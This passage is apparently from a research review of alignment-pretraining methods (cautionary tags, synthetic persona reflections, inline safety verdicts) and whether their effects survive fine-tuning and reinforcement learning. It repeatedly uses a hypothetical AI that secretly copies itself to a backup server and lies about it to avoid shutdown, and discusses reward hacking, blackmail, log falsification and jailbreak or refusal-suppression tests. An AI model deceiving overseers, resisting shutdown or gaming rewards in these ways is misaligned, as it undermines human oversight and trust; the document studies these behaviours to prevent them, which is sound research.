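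The amount of text also mattered. The method had little effect with 10 million tokens of documents and worked best with 300 million, where the rate of harmful advice was 26%. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rate was 38%. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for these patterns.

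### What this predicts for a cautionary tag

Unlike an inoculation prompt, which requests the bad behaviour, a cautionary tag marks it as something to avoid. The formula from Wichers and colleagues suggests that this difference in wording could matter a great deal. Suppose a model initially lies in 20% of untagged shutdown scenes, every tagged scene in training contains a lie, and *k* is 0.8.

| Effect of the tag before training on the stories | Lies in tagged scenes before training | Predicted lies in untagged scenes after training |
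|---|---|---|
| The model expects a lie | 95% | 24% |
| The tag means nothing yet | 20% | 84% |
| The model expects honesty | 5% | 96% |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the untagged honest scenes that would lower the last column. But the calculation suggests that a tag should describe the text that follows, for example "the AI in this passage deceives someone". A tag worded as "AIs must always tell the truth" could backfire if the model treated it as a sign that the AI was about to be honest. Wichers and colleagues saw this reversal in some cases when they tested GPT-4.1 mini. A developer who wants to state the norm might do better to put it after the lie.

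A new token would offer the least protection when it first appears in training, and more as the model learns what it predicts. This is a reason to introduce tags early, when, judging by *Alignment Pretraining*, stories about misaligned AI may also do less harm. The developer could instead first teach the model what the token means, as O'Brien and colleagues did before their fine-tuning. Either way, the training data would need plenty of untagged scenes in which AIs under pressure tell the truth.

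The weakest step in this argument is extending the results from fine-tuning to pretraining. In the inoculation experiments, the bad behaviour was the model's own answer to a user, so training acted directly on the assistant. In a novel, the liar is another character, and the lie affects the assistant only through similarities the model later finds between the two. A tag might therefore have less to prevent, but it would also have to work across much more varied texts and remain effective through a long post-training process. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags did change what the model stored during training, but they affected its belief in simple facts, not a tendency to deceive.

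A direct test would train otherwise identical models on the same stories with a cautionary tag, with a meaningless token in the same places, or with neither. It would then compare how often the models deceive people when the tag is absent. The test needs the meaningless token because O'Brien and colleagues' baking documents show that a marked context can reduce misconduct even when the mark has nothing to do with misconduct.

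## Giving the assistant its own marked persona in pretraining

A cautionary tag marks the characters an assistant should not resemble. A developer can also do the reverse and mark only the voice that will become the assistant. The model would then train on the story about the backup server, including the lie, as ordinary text. The marked voice would be honest in every document where it appeared, and the developer would put the same mark in front of every reply in post-training.

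Marking the assistant avoids the worst problem of a one-sided tag, which is that every lie the classifier misses counts as evidence that the untagged assistant lies. If the mark belongs to the assistant, unmarked text, including any missed lies, belongs to other speakers. The chat template also supplies the mark whenever people use the model.

The separation between the assistant and everyone else may not hold, because post-training teaches the model that the assistant is an AI, and almost everything the model has read about AIs is unmarked. The developer also has to write the persona's lines, since no existing text contains them.

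### Stories about benevolent beings

The simplest version is to give the persona a new name and write stories about it. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report from the project that produced them, describes forty thousand stories, each about ten thousand words long, in which beings of an invented kind are unfailingly helpful to people. Settings include ancient Egypt, Song-dynasty China and the Great Depression, and the being may be an adviser, an elder or an ordinary member of a household. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The letters XXF stand in for the name, and a developer can replace them with any unused symbol. The plan was to bypass portrayals of AI on the web by telling the finished model that it is one of these beings.

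Some principles were awkward to turn into stories. A story about avoiding racism or preventing the end of the world seemed to need a villain who was racist or wanted to end the world, and the project could only sometimes avoid this.

An appendix to *Alignment Pretraining* reports a test that added 28,872 stories of this kind, about 346 million tokens, to the midtraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. When told it was the special token, this model chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on unfiltered web text. *Special Persona Training* calls the results "mildly positive".

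Even that may overstate the stories' effect, because the team had removed most writing about AI from the story model's training data, which lowers the misalignment rate by itself. The comparison with the unfiltered model therefore can't show how much the stories contributed.

Tice and colleagues offer several explanations of why the stories had much less effect than their main synthetic documents, which are short and dense. A story spends most of its words on plot, scenery and other characters. Its situations are usually low-stakes, and a model of this size may fail to generalise from kindness in a village to a choice about deceiving its developers. The dense documents also closely resemble the test questions. The new name is probably not the main weakness, because fiction about kindly AIs that used no special token also did badly. The team says it still lacks a direct test, which would use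 dense documents about the special token.

*Special Persona Training* concludes that direct, repetitive statements work better than fiction. It also expresses doubt that anyone should deploy the approach, because a model told that it is a benevolent angel may become confused about what it is. This is the reverse of the honesty problem with "this is not you". One reader suggested keeping the angel but making the description metaphorically true, with humanity summoning it through a great silicon circle, meaning a server farm.

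*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay from June 2026, extends the concern to synthetic role models in general. Language models are good at telling where a text came from, and nothing else in the corpus refers to these stories and articles. A capable model might therefore recognise them as fabrications and develop a persona that deeply mistrusts its makers. The essay presents this as speculation, but it cites experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which a model learned less from statements marked as coming from an unreliable source.

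### How Synthetic Persona Pretraining works

Minder and colleagues do without an invented creature. In their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the marked voice is the assistant's own, and it comments on real documents. Applied to the story about the backup server, the method might interrupt the text after the system's denial, insert a special assistant token, and add a reflection like this invented one:

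> "The system has just lied to the engineer. I would have mentioned the copy, because anyone deciding whether to switch me off should have the facts."

The story then continues. Real reflections also cite numbered articles of the constitution where they apply, and when the text is harmless, they are often a single short sentence. Each reflection appears at a random point in the document, though rarely near the start.

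For a document *x* with a reflection *r* inserted after token *k*, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(*x*ₜ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁) − Σⱼ log π(*r*ⱼ | *x*₁…*x*ₖ, *a*, *r*₁…*r*ⱼ₋₁),

where *a* is the assistant token. The team masked the loss on *a* itself. The first sum involves only the document. Minder and colleagues prevented the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection, and numbered the positions as if the reflection weren't there.

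Unlike a cautionary tag, a reflection does not change what the model learns from the lie. If the method works, it is because the assistant has its own voice, not because the model has learned less about lying.

The reflections covered about 10% of the documents but made up only about 0.5% of the training tokens. Writing them took roughly 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the larger of the two models, although the GPU-hours needed do not grow with the size of the model.

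Half of the annotated text was supposed to be harmful, but the classifier that selected it often flagged harmless text. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 975 documents with the worst grade, it confirmed the grade for 2.7% and found 61% to be harmless. Typical mistakes were source code, spam and safety data sheets. The classifier was also built to detect harmful content in general, so it might well have graded a politely worded lie by an AI as safe. The experiment therefore mainly tests giving the assistant a voice, and only incidentally tests commenting on deceptive AI.

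The team trained five versions of each model:

| Version | Treatment in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | No reflections |
| Filtered | No reflections, and no training on the documents graded harmful |
| From the start | Reflections throughout |
| Midtraining only | Ordinary at first, with all the reflections in the final stage |
| Both | Reflections throughout, then all of them again in the final stage |

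The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, while the larger ones had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. All five versions then had the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, in the same first-person voice and with the same citations. The models received no preference training or reinforcement learning.

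### Results at two scales

Minder and colleagues wrote 678 questions to test whether a model follows the constitution without seeing it. Each question offers four actions that sound defensible, but only one complies with the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to compost food scraps. The right answer is to publish the real figures and let people decide. The wrong answers include enrolling everybody automatically and shaming those who refuse.

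A second test used two-choice dilemmas for an AI from the published set AIRiskDilemmas. In one, a person asks the AI directly what it is, and concealing the answer counts as deception. Neither the reflections nor the post-training targeted these scenarios. The team found that many of the original labels were wrong, so it used only dilemmas whose labels were confirmed on review. The models ranked in the same order with or without the excluded dilemmas.

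The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of the model with reflections from the start.

| Test | Over the ordinary model, 1.7B | Over the ordinary model, 3B | Over midtraining only, 1.7B | Over midtraining only, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in the AI dilemmas | 2 | 18 | 4 | 19 |
| More correct answers on the hardest constitution questions | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |

On the full set of constitution questions, the advantage over the ordinary model was about 11 points at both sizes. The scores were 37% versus 26% for the smaller models and 67% versus 55% for the larger ones, and guessing would give 25%. Filtering did little by comparison. The small filtered model scored 30%, and the larger one showed no improvement on the dilemmas like the one from the early reflections.

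An advantage that grows with scale is encouraging, since many safety methods look best on small models. But the team tested only two sizes, which differ in training data as well as parameter count. They trained each version once, so the published margins of error don't account for variation between training runs.

Deception showed one of the largest improvements among the kinds of risky choice, along with power-seeking, privacy violations and gaming a measure of success. The exception was resistance to correction by humans, where the ordinary model did best. That exception matters for the backup server story, which involves both deception and resistance to shutdown. A persona that values truthfulness would presumably admit to having made the copy, but it might still make one.

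The timing results conflict with those in *Alignment Pretraining*, where adding documents about well-behaved AIs only in midtraining gave most of the benefit. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 14% for a model trained on the documents only in midtraining, 9% for one trained on them throughout, and 34% for one trained on none. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, reflections added only in midtraining did not improve results on the AI dilemmas. One possible explanation is that the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe the same situations as the test, and a model can learn specific conduct late. The reflections never mention the situations in the dilemmas, so the model has to apply general values, which may take longer exposure to learn.

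Every model trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model into a harmful answer, better than the ordinary and filtered models did. Adding reflections only in midtraining worked as well as including them from the start, or slightly better. The models with reflections were no more likely to refuse harmless requests.

All the scores for values come from the probabilities that a model assigned to the listed options. The models are too small and hedge too much for the team to judge their free writing, and nobody has yet tested the method on a model that acts on its own with software tools. It is much easier for a model to choose "disclose" from two options than to volunteer the truth halfway through a task.

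### "I would" and "the assistant would"

A reflection can state the same values in the first or third person. To test whether this matters, Minder and colleagues trained additional 1.7-billion-parameter models, changing one feature of the reflections at a time.

With third-person reflections, the model performed about as well as the ordinary one on the constitution questions, though it resisted jailbreaks slightly better. Replacing the reflections with short summaries of the documents gave the same result. This control rules out the possibility that any well-written synthetic text would have produced the gain.

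Cautionary tags are inherently in the third person. "The AI in this passage deceives someone" describes another character and doesn't have the assistant say anything itself. The result suggests that such a label, even a long and thoughtful one, would do little to build good values in the assistant. This experiment did not test whether the label would stop the passage from doing harm. The evidence is also thin, since the best of these small models scored only 12 points above guessing, and the improvement on AI dilemmas had not yet appeared at this size.

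Other variations affect how a developer might annotate a corpus:

- **Both kinds of document.** Commenting only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, weakened both constitution following and resistance to jailbreaks.
- **Learning from the document.** When the model trained on the reflections but not on the harmful documents themselves, its constitution score fell back to about the ordinary level. The documents seem to be useful as training text, and not just as something to comment on.
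- **Position.** Moving every reflection to the end of its document clearly lowered the constitution score.

If these results carry over, a developer who wants the assistant to comment on stories about deceptive AI should also have it comment on stories about honest AI, and should keep training on the stories.

### Persona binding

A good persona learned in pretraining doesn't help if post-training selects a different one. Post-training has to attach the assistant to the persona that speaks in the reflections, not to a similar one that is merely polite. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding.

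The Bayesian formula from the persona selection model shows why the choice of post-training data could matter so much. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a 10% probability to the assistant being the voice from the reflections. An ordinary helpful answer, like the earlier cake recipe, leaves that probability unchanged. Now suppose an answer in the style of the reflections is five times as likely from that voice as from the alternatives. Three such answers multiply the odds by 125, from 1 to 9 to about 14 to 1, which raises the probability to 93%. These numbers are invented, and real fine-tuning is messier, but the measured results follow a similar pattern.

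At the end of pretraining, the larger model with reflections from the start differed little from the ordinary one. It scored 52% on the constitution questions against 49%, which could easily be chance, and made risky choices in the dilemmas 2.8 points less often. After identical post-training, which gave the assistant a voice matching the reflections, the gap in the dilemmas was 18.2 points. The growth is approximate because the tests before and after post-training used different prompts.

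A test with missing articles gives more direct evidence. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every conversation that cited it, post-trained the model on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. The ordinary model never cited the missing article because it had never seen it. The model pretrained with reflections from the start still cited it, on average, 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The assistant's answers therefore drew on something the model had learned only in pretraining. The effect is modest, since most of the citations disappeared and a model can quote a rule against manipulation without obeying it.

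The cause of the binding is less clear, because the team's preliminary report and final paper point to different factors. In post-training, both experiments varied the token that opens the assistant's turn and the style of the answers.

| | Preliminary report | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
| Main evidence | Five jailbreak tests | AI dilemmas, constitution questions and eight jailbreak tests |
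| Different assistant token in post-training | Jailbreak benefit gone, with attacks succeeding slightly more often than against the ordinary model | Small effect |
| Ordinary answers in place of matching ones | With the right token, attacks still succeeded about 60% less often than against the ordinary model | Advantage on the AI dilemmas gone |

The preliminary report suggested that the token was decisive and the style of the answers secondary, but the final paper suggests the reverse. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns jailbreaks and the second concerns choices in dilemmas, which the earlier work didn't measure. The final paper still deserves more weight because it used a larger model and harder tests. In the preliminary tests, attacks succeeded so rarely (1.7% of the time against the best model) that small changes could look dramatic.

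The later result is harder for a label designer to apply. Reusing a token takes no extra work, but matching the data means rewriting the post-training conversations so that the assistant sounds like the persona from pretraining, and commercial post-training has many other purposes. The experiment also did not establish which kind of match matters. One model wrote both the reflections and the matching answers, with the same constitution and the same habit of citing it, and some examples of each gave the persona facts about its identity, such as its name, Cato. The benefit could come from shared values, from a shared style that helps the model recognise the speaker, or from both.

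*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that early personas last. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, and shifting the activations along it strengthens or weakens that trait. Vectors taken from an early stage of pretraining still steered the same traits after post-training, which had mostly changed how strongly the traits showed. This makes it plausible that a persona could be installed early, but the assistant won't necessarily display a trait just because researchers can still steer it.

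Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. The claim about values goes further than their evidence. Their post-training was short and purely supervised, and Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated a Claude model's misconduct in their tests by training it on a small set of well-chosen conversations.

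### Stress tests

Minder and colleagues next tried to break the link between the assistant and its persona. In one test, they replaced the finished model's chat template with a plain transcript of a user and an assistant. In another, they altered the network to suppress its tendency to refuse. Both changes made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and resistance fell most in the models with reflections. The researchers suggest that cleaner training may give a model a sharper internal representation of harmful behaviour, which is easier to find and switch off.

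The models' values held up better than their refusals. Replacing the template hardly changed the answers to the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Suppressing refusals worsened these answers more, but the models with reflections from the start remained the best aligned on both tests. General ability barely changed in either case.

In a third test, the researchers gave each finished model ordinary further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to the persona. Every model became worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, though those with early reflections kept their lead. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety conversations, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples, brought compliance back to about 2% and restored most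 of the lost alignment.

The amount of safety data in the original post-training mattered less for values. The team varied it from none to 60% of the conversations, and the models with early reflections scored best on the constitution questions and the dilemmas at every level. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first 5% and only a little after that.

These results distinguish refusal from a preference for truthfulness, which people often call by the same name. Refusal is a narrow habit that a change of format or a little unrelated training can remove, and that a few thousand examples can restore. A preference for truthfulness, at least as these tests measure it, is harder to remove. Lying about a backup server is a failure of truthfulness, because no one has asked the system for anything it ought to refuse. Minder and colleagues list whether the preference would survive reinforcement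 learning among their main open questions.

### Safety verdicts between segments

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses marked comments that have no personality. It splits the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserts a verdict after each one. A small classifier labels the segment as safe or unsafe. The verdict, placed between special marks, is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The end-of-text token follows each unsafe verdict, so that the model learns to stop there. In post-training, the assistant's answers have the same verdicts between their segments, and the first verdict applies to the user's request.

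The aim is for the model to monitor its own writing. At a fixed place, the model gives a verdict on the text just before it. This works with ordinary decoding, unlike SafeLM's scattered tags.

Li and colleagues trained models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. At every size, the models with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training were the hardest to jailbreak. The main model, with 1.7 billion parameters, recognised 91% of unsafe answers when trained with verdicts in both stages, compared with 80% when they were added only in post-training. Using verdicts in both stages also led to slightly more false alarms, but made the model less likely to stop writing verdicts when under attack. The gap in recognising unsafe text narrowed as models grew, so a large model might learn most of this skill from post-training alone.

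Using verdicts only in pretraining did not work. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between web text and post-training conversations, and conclude that post-training has to include verdicts too. They independently reached much the same finding as the work on persona binding, though their mark is not tied to a character.

They also built a small artificial world to show why safe training text may not be enough. Its texts describe the health effects of various compounds. Explaining a compound's side effects is acceptable, but naming a compound that will cause a given harm is not. When the researchers removed every forbidden statement, the model could still infer the answers by reversing the permitted ones, and attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to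 54%. Combining verdicts with the milder filter reduced successful attacks to between 2% and 8% and left accuracy at 75%.

Deception is probably similar, because a model can infer how a machine might lie from the many stories about people who lie. A running verdict could help with lies that no data filter would have prevented. But the verdict is only as good as the classifier behind it, and one that checks for violence or dangerous instructions a hundred words at a time would miss a lie such as "I don't have access to that server." Adapting the method to deception would require an annotator that tracks what information the system has. The verdict would still come after the lie, so the developer would have to hold back each segment until the model had produced its verdict.

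The protection also depends on who controls the model afterwards. When testing further training, Li and colleagues assumed that the developer could mix about 30 of the original post-training examples into any new data and make each answer begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 80% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

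## What post-training does to the tag's effect

Suppose a cautionary tag has worked as intended by the end of pretraining. In the example of a thousand shutdown passages, the base model continues an untagged scene with deception 11.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a model trained without tags. Post-training can erase this advantage in three ways. The chat template may omit the signal that selected the honest distribution, fine-tuning may overwrite what the model learned about tagged and untagged text, or reinforcement learning may reward the behaviour that the tag marked as cautionary. A developer can correct a template in minutes and can mix tagged text into fine-tuning, but can fix a reward that favours deception only by changing the reward.

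### A chat template without the signal

A two-sided scheme fails if the template leaves out the good token. A one-sided tag seems to avoid this problem, because it needs nothing in the template. But novels and news reports don't contain the turn markers of a chat template, so the model may not read a missing tag there as it would in ordinary text. It may treat the conversation as text that nobody checked. If it gives that possibility a weight of 20%, the deception rate is

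0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 11.5% ≈ 23%.

A developer can check for this by putting the token back. If the good token makes the finished model more honest, or the cautionary tag makes it much more deceptive, the model retains the distinction and the template is causing the problem. Published evidence on how much the template matters is mixed. In the final paper on Synthetic Persona Pretraining, changing the assistant's token had little effect, but the safety verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* worked only when post-training included them too.

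### Fine-tuning that overwrites the association

Fine-tuning can remove what a model learned earlier, even when the new data doesn't contradict it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

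A learned token's effect has survived a much longer stage of training. Before O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their model on harmful advice, they trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, about 258 million tokens, that never mentioned the quarantine token. The token still helped to contain the harmful advice afterwards. Their model was fifteen times the size of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's and had been trained on about sixty times as much text teaching the relevant lesson. Either difference might explain why the lesson lasted, but nothing in those conversations contradicted what the model had learned about the token.

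A small amount of contradiction can do much more damage. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter that shares the work out fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter base model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost lead to the same choice.

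When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and the same share of contrary examples reduced this to 46%.

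In conversation, the two charter-trained models described and endorsed the charter about equally often, although one rarely obeyed it. A developer who asked a model for its views on lying might likewise not notice that the tag had stopped working. Most conditions in the experiment had only one training run, and the test was severe because the 164 examples demonstrated the exact choice it measured. But 2% of the conversations in a real assistant's post-training data could easily show the assistant telling a white lie or hiding a mistake.

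Other research suggests that what a model learns in pretraining is the hardest to remove. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and derive a rule about what happens when further fine-tuning disturbs it. The model's fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

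|*D*ᵢ| · Δᵢ ≈ the same value for every dataset *i*,

where |*D*ᵢ| is the size of the dataset and Δᵢ is how far the model moves away from it. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest stretches least. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the disturbance moves the model a thousand times further from its alignment training than from its pretraining.

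In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and vice versa. Training a later version to answer like an earlier one was easier than the reverse for all three models and all three datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

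If this is right, a tag in pretraining has a lasting benefit, because it changes the behaviour that the model returns to. When later training disturbs the assistant, it would drift back towards deceiving people 11.5% of the time rather than 70%. The evidence for such a return is indirect. The second experiment trained the models directly on unsafe answers, so their decline doesn't prove that they were returning to what they had learned in pretraining. The theory also pools all the training data and ignores its order. On this theory, 190 million tokens about a charter should have outweighed 164 examples, but they did not. A tag introduced in midtraining would also cover little data by pretraining standards, so the model might retain it only weakly.

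The experiment by Sam and colleagues on when to start safety measures gives more direct evidence about a real tag. Safe Beam Search still worked best on the models tagged from the start, both after instruction training that included safety examples and after an epoch of training on mathematics problems. Those models also kept the clearest internal separation of safe and harmful text after instruction training. Starting early improved this separation only slightly in models trained without tags, so the tag itself seems to be responsible for much of it. The association between the tag and harmful text can therefore last through post-training, at least in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. If these models saw tagged examples again in post-training, as the group's earlier model SafeLM did, that would have helped preserve the association.

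With ordinary decoding, starting later still produced the safest models after instruction training, while starting about 20% of the way through pretraining worked best after the mathematics training. Sam and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models absorb safety training more deeply once they have a stable grasp of language, and that starting too early may teach them shallow rules.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards deception

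In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Training then maximises

E[*r*(*x*)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for answer *x*, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result is

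π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is thus proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). As in Bayes' rule, the original model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the ideal model would give only the highest-scoring answer, whatever it had learned in pretraining.

If a deceptive answer in a shutdown scene earns *d* more reward than an honest one, training multiplies the odds of deception by exp(*d*/β). When *d* is 2β, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4, so a deception rate of 11.5% (odds of about 0.13) rises to 49% (odds of 0.96). The table compares a model trained with the tag and one trained without it.

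| Reward for deception compared with honesty | Deception rate, starting from 11.5% | Deception rate, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2β lower | 1.7% | 24.0% |
| The same | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| 2β higher | 49.0% | 94.5% |
| 6β higher | 98.1% | 99.9% |

The tag helps most when the reward is neutral or discourages deception. With a penalty of 2β for deception, the model trained with the tag almost stops deceiving people, while the untagged model still deceives them about a quarter of the time. With an advantage of 6β for deception, the tag makes almost no practical difference. The odds of deception in the two models differ by a factor of 18 in every row. Since exp(2.9) is about 18, the tag offsets a reward advantage of about 2.9β. If the advantage is larger than that, the model trained with the tag ends up more deceptive than the untagged model was before reinforcement learning.

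A real training run may stop well short of this ideal result. Hubinger and colleagues note that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula also assumes the model produces both kinds of answer often enough to learn from them. Even if deception is rewarded, a model that almost never deceives people may take a long time to learn it.

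Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that reinforcement learning can unexpectedly introduce deception. For example, if a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model that hides a shortcut may get a higher reward than one that reports it couldn't solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken a motive that it doesn't penalise. Baines and colleagues ran their dispatcher task on a 26-billion-parameter model, again using examples where following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew lead to the same choice. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter-trained model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference fell to 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. The formula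 would not predict this, because both motives earned the same reward. Perhaps training favoured the cheapest crew because comparing prices is simpler than applying several rules.

The team also trained models that reasoned in writing before answering. Among these, the charter-trained model had a moderate lead before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after 256 steps. It sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

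In one experiment, a learned token's effect survived training that rewarded bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice while the instructions placed the model in quarantine mode. Models without protection gave bad answers almost all the time, even under ordinary instructions. Models trained earlier on documents covering a broad mix of misconduct gave almost no bad answers outside the mode in any run. Narrower sets of documents failed to keep bad answers confined to the mode in at least one run, as did inoculation prompting.

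That protection depended on having the token in the prompt while the model was being rewarded. A cautionary tag would normally be absent then, so the model would learn any rewarded deception as the assistant's untagged behaviour. A developer could add the tag to training tasks that are easy to cheat on, but then a tag meaning "this is not you" would precede the model's own answers.

### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning model

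The most thorough test of whether such effects survive reinforcement learning is OpenAI's March 2026 study. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* in which an AI acts well (about 340 million tokens), trained the second on the same number in which an AI acts badly, and gave the third no extra documents.

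All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents. All three performed about equally well on tests of science and programming.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. All three versions chose the aligned answer much more often, and the gaps between them were smaller, than in the original experiment. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

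Seven further tests used chat or written scenarios. One resampled the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations that were likely to draw out deception. Others measured compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, willingness to remove safety checks, and concern for people's long-term wellbeing. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The version trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on the wellbeing test. Both scored at least as well as the version without extra documents on every test, and clearly better on the blackmail and wellbeing tests.

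In the last group of tests, the model acted as an agent. Some tests gave it chances to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and others were programming tasks it could pass only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests. The version trained on aligned documents did best on tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking a long document.

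The researchers have no good explanation for the cases in which misaligned documents led to better behaviour. They suggest that both kinds of document may make AI misconduct more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. They relate this to earlier findings that bad text can be useful in training, especially with added context, and list rewriting, control sequences and inoculation prompts as ways to add it. A cautionary tag is a control sequence, but none of the documents in the study had one, so the results support tagging only indirectly. If unlabelled stories about bad AIs already helped, a tag might have had little harm to prevent in this model.

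The study tested only one set of documents at one point in training, and the researchers suggest that the effect may last better if the model sees them earlier. A model that has read many scenarios like these may also be better at recognising tests, and so behave well in them without being better aligned.

### Where the effect lasted

Kutasov and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result at Anthropic. They started reinforcement learning from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training on conversations and tool use. The other three were first trained on documents about the principles in Anthropic's constitution. One of these was then given the same general training, another was trained on carefully written examples of harmless behaviour, and the third was trained on examples of answering questions about its own values.

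The team then trained all four versions with reinforcement learning designed to reward harmless behaviour. The documents still improved results on the tests of misconduct, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues say that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. Misconduct also declined in the version that had not been trained on the documents, which is part of their evidence that reinforcement learning had not caused Claude's earlier blackmail.

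The researchers do not extend this claim to every kind of reinforcement learning, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in tasks that encourage it. Persona binding was also incomplete, meaning that the model did not fully apply to itself what the documents said about Claude, even though they referred to it by name. Its answers fitted the constitution better when the researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what it believed itself, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A cautionary tag gives the model even less to apply to itself, because it describes only what other characters do.

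Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues published in 2026, tests a different kind of persistence. The developer trains a base model on documents about a model specification, a written account of how the model should behave, and then fine-tunes it on examples of good behaviour. Those examples often fit more than one motive, and according to Baines and colleagues, the method can influence which motive the model learns from them. The documents affect how the model interprets later training that leaves the motive open, so they don't have to withstand training that opposes them.

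Baines and colleagues reproduced this in their dispatcher experiment, where the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time until a few examples contradicted it. Much post-training leaves the assistant's motive unclear in the same way. An assistant may give a correct answer because it is honest or because it wants approval. If tagged stories have taught the model that lying machines are a separate category, it may be more likely to attribute the correct answer to honesty.

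### Why the results differ

The amount of text does not explain the difference between OpenAI's result and Anthropic's, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest set of documents had about 350 million. Neither company publishes the sizes of the models involved, so the effect of model size is hard to judge.

The documents' contents differed more. Anthropic's discussed Claude by name and set out its principles, and the company then trained the model to be Claude. OpenAI's were scenarios about various fictional AIs. Both sets gave reasons for good behaviour, so the presence of reasons can't fully explain the difference. Stories with a cautionary tag would also be about other AIs, which makes OpenAI's weak result the more relevant one.

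The later training differed too. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which matches the top row of the table, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. *Alignment Pretraining* used no reinforcement learning, and the gap between its models also outlasted post-training.

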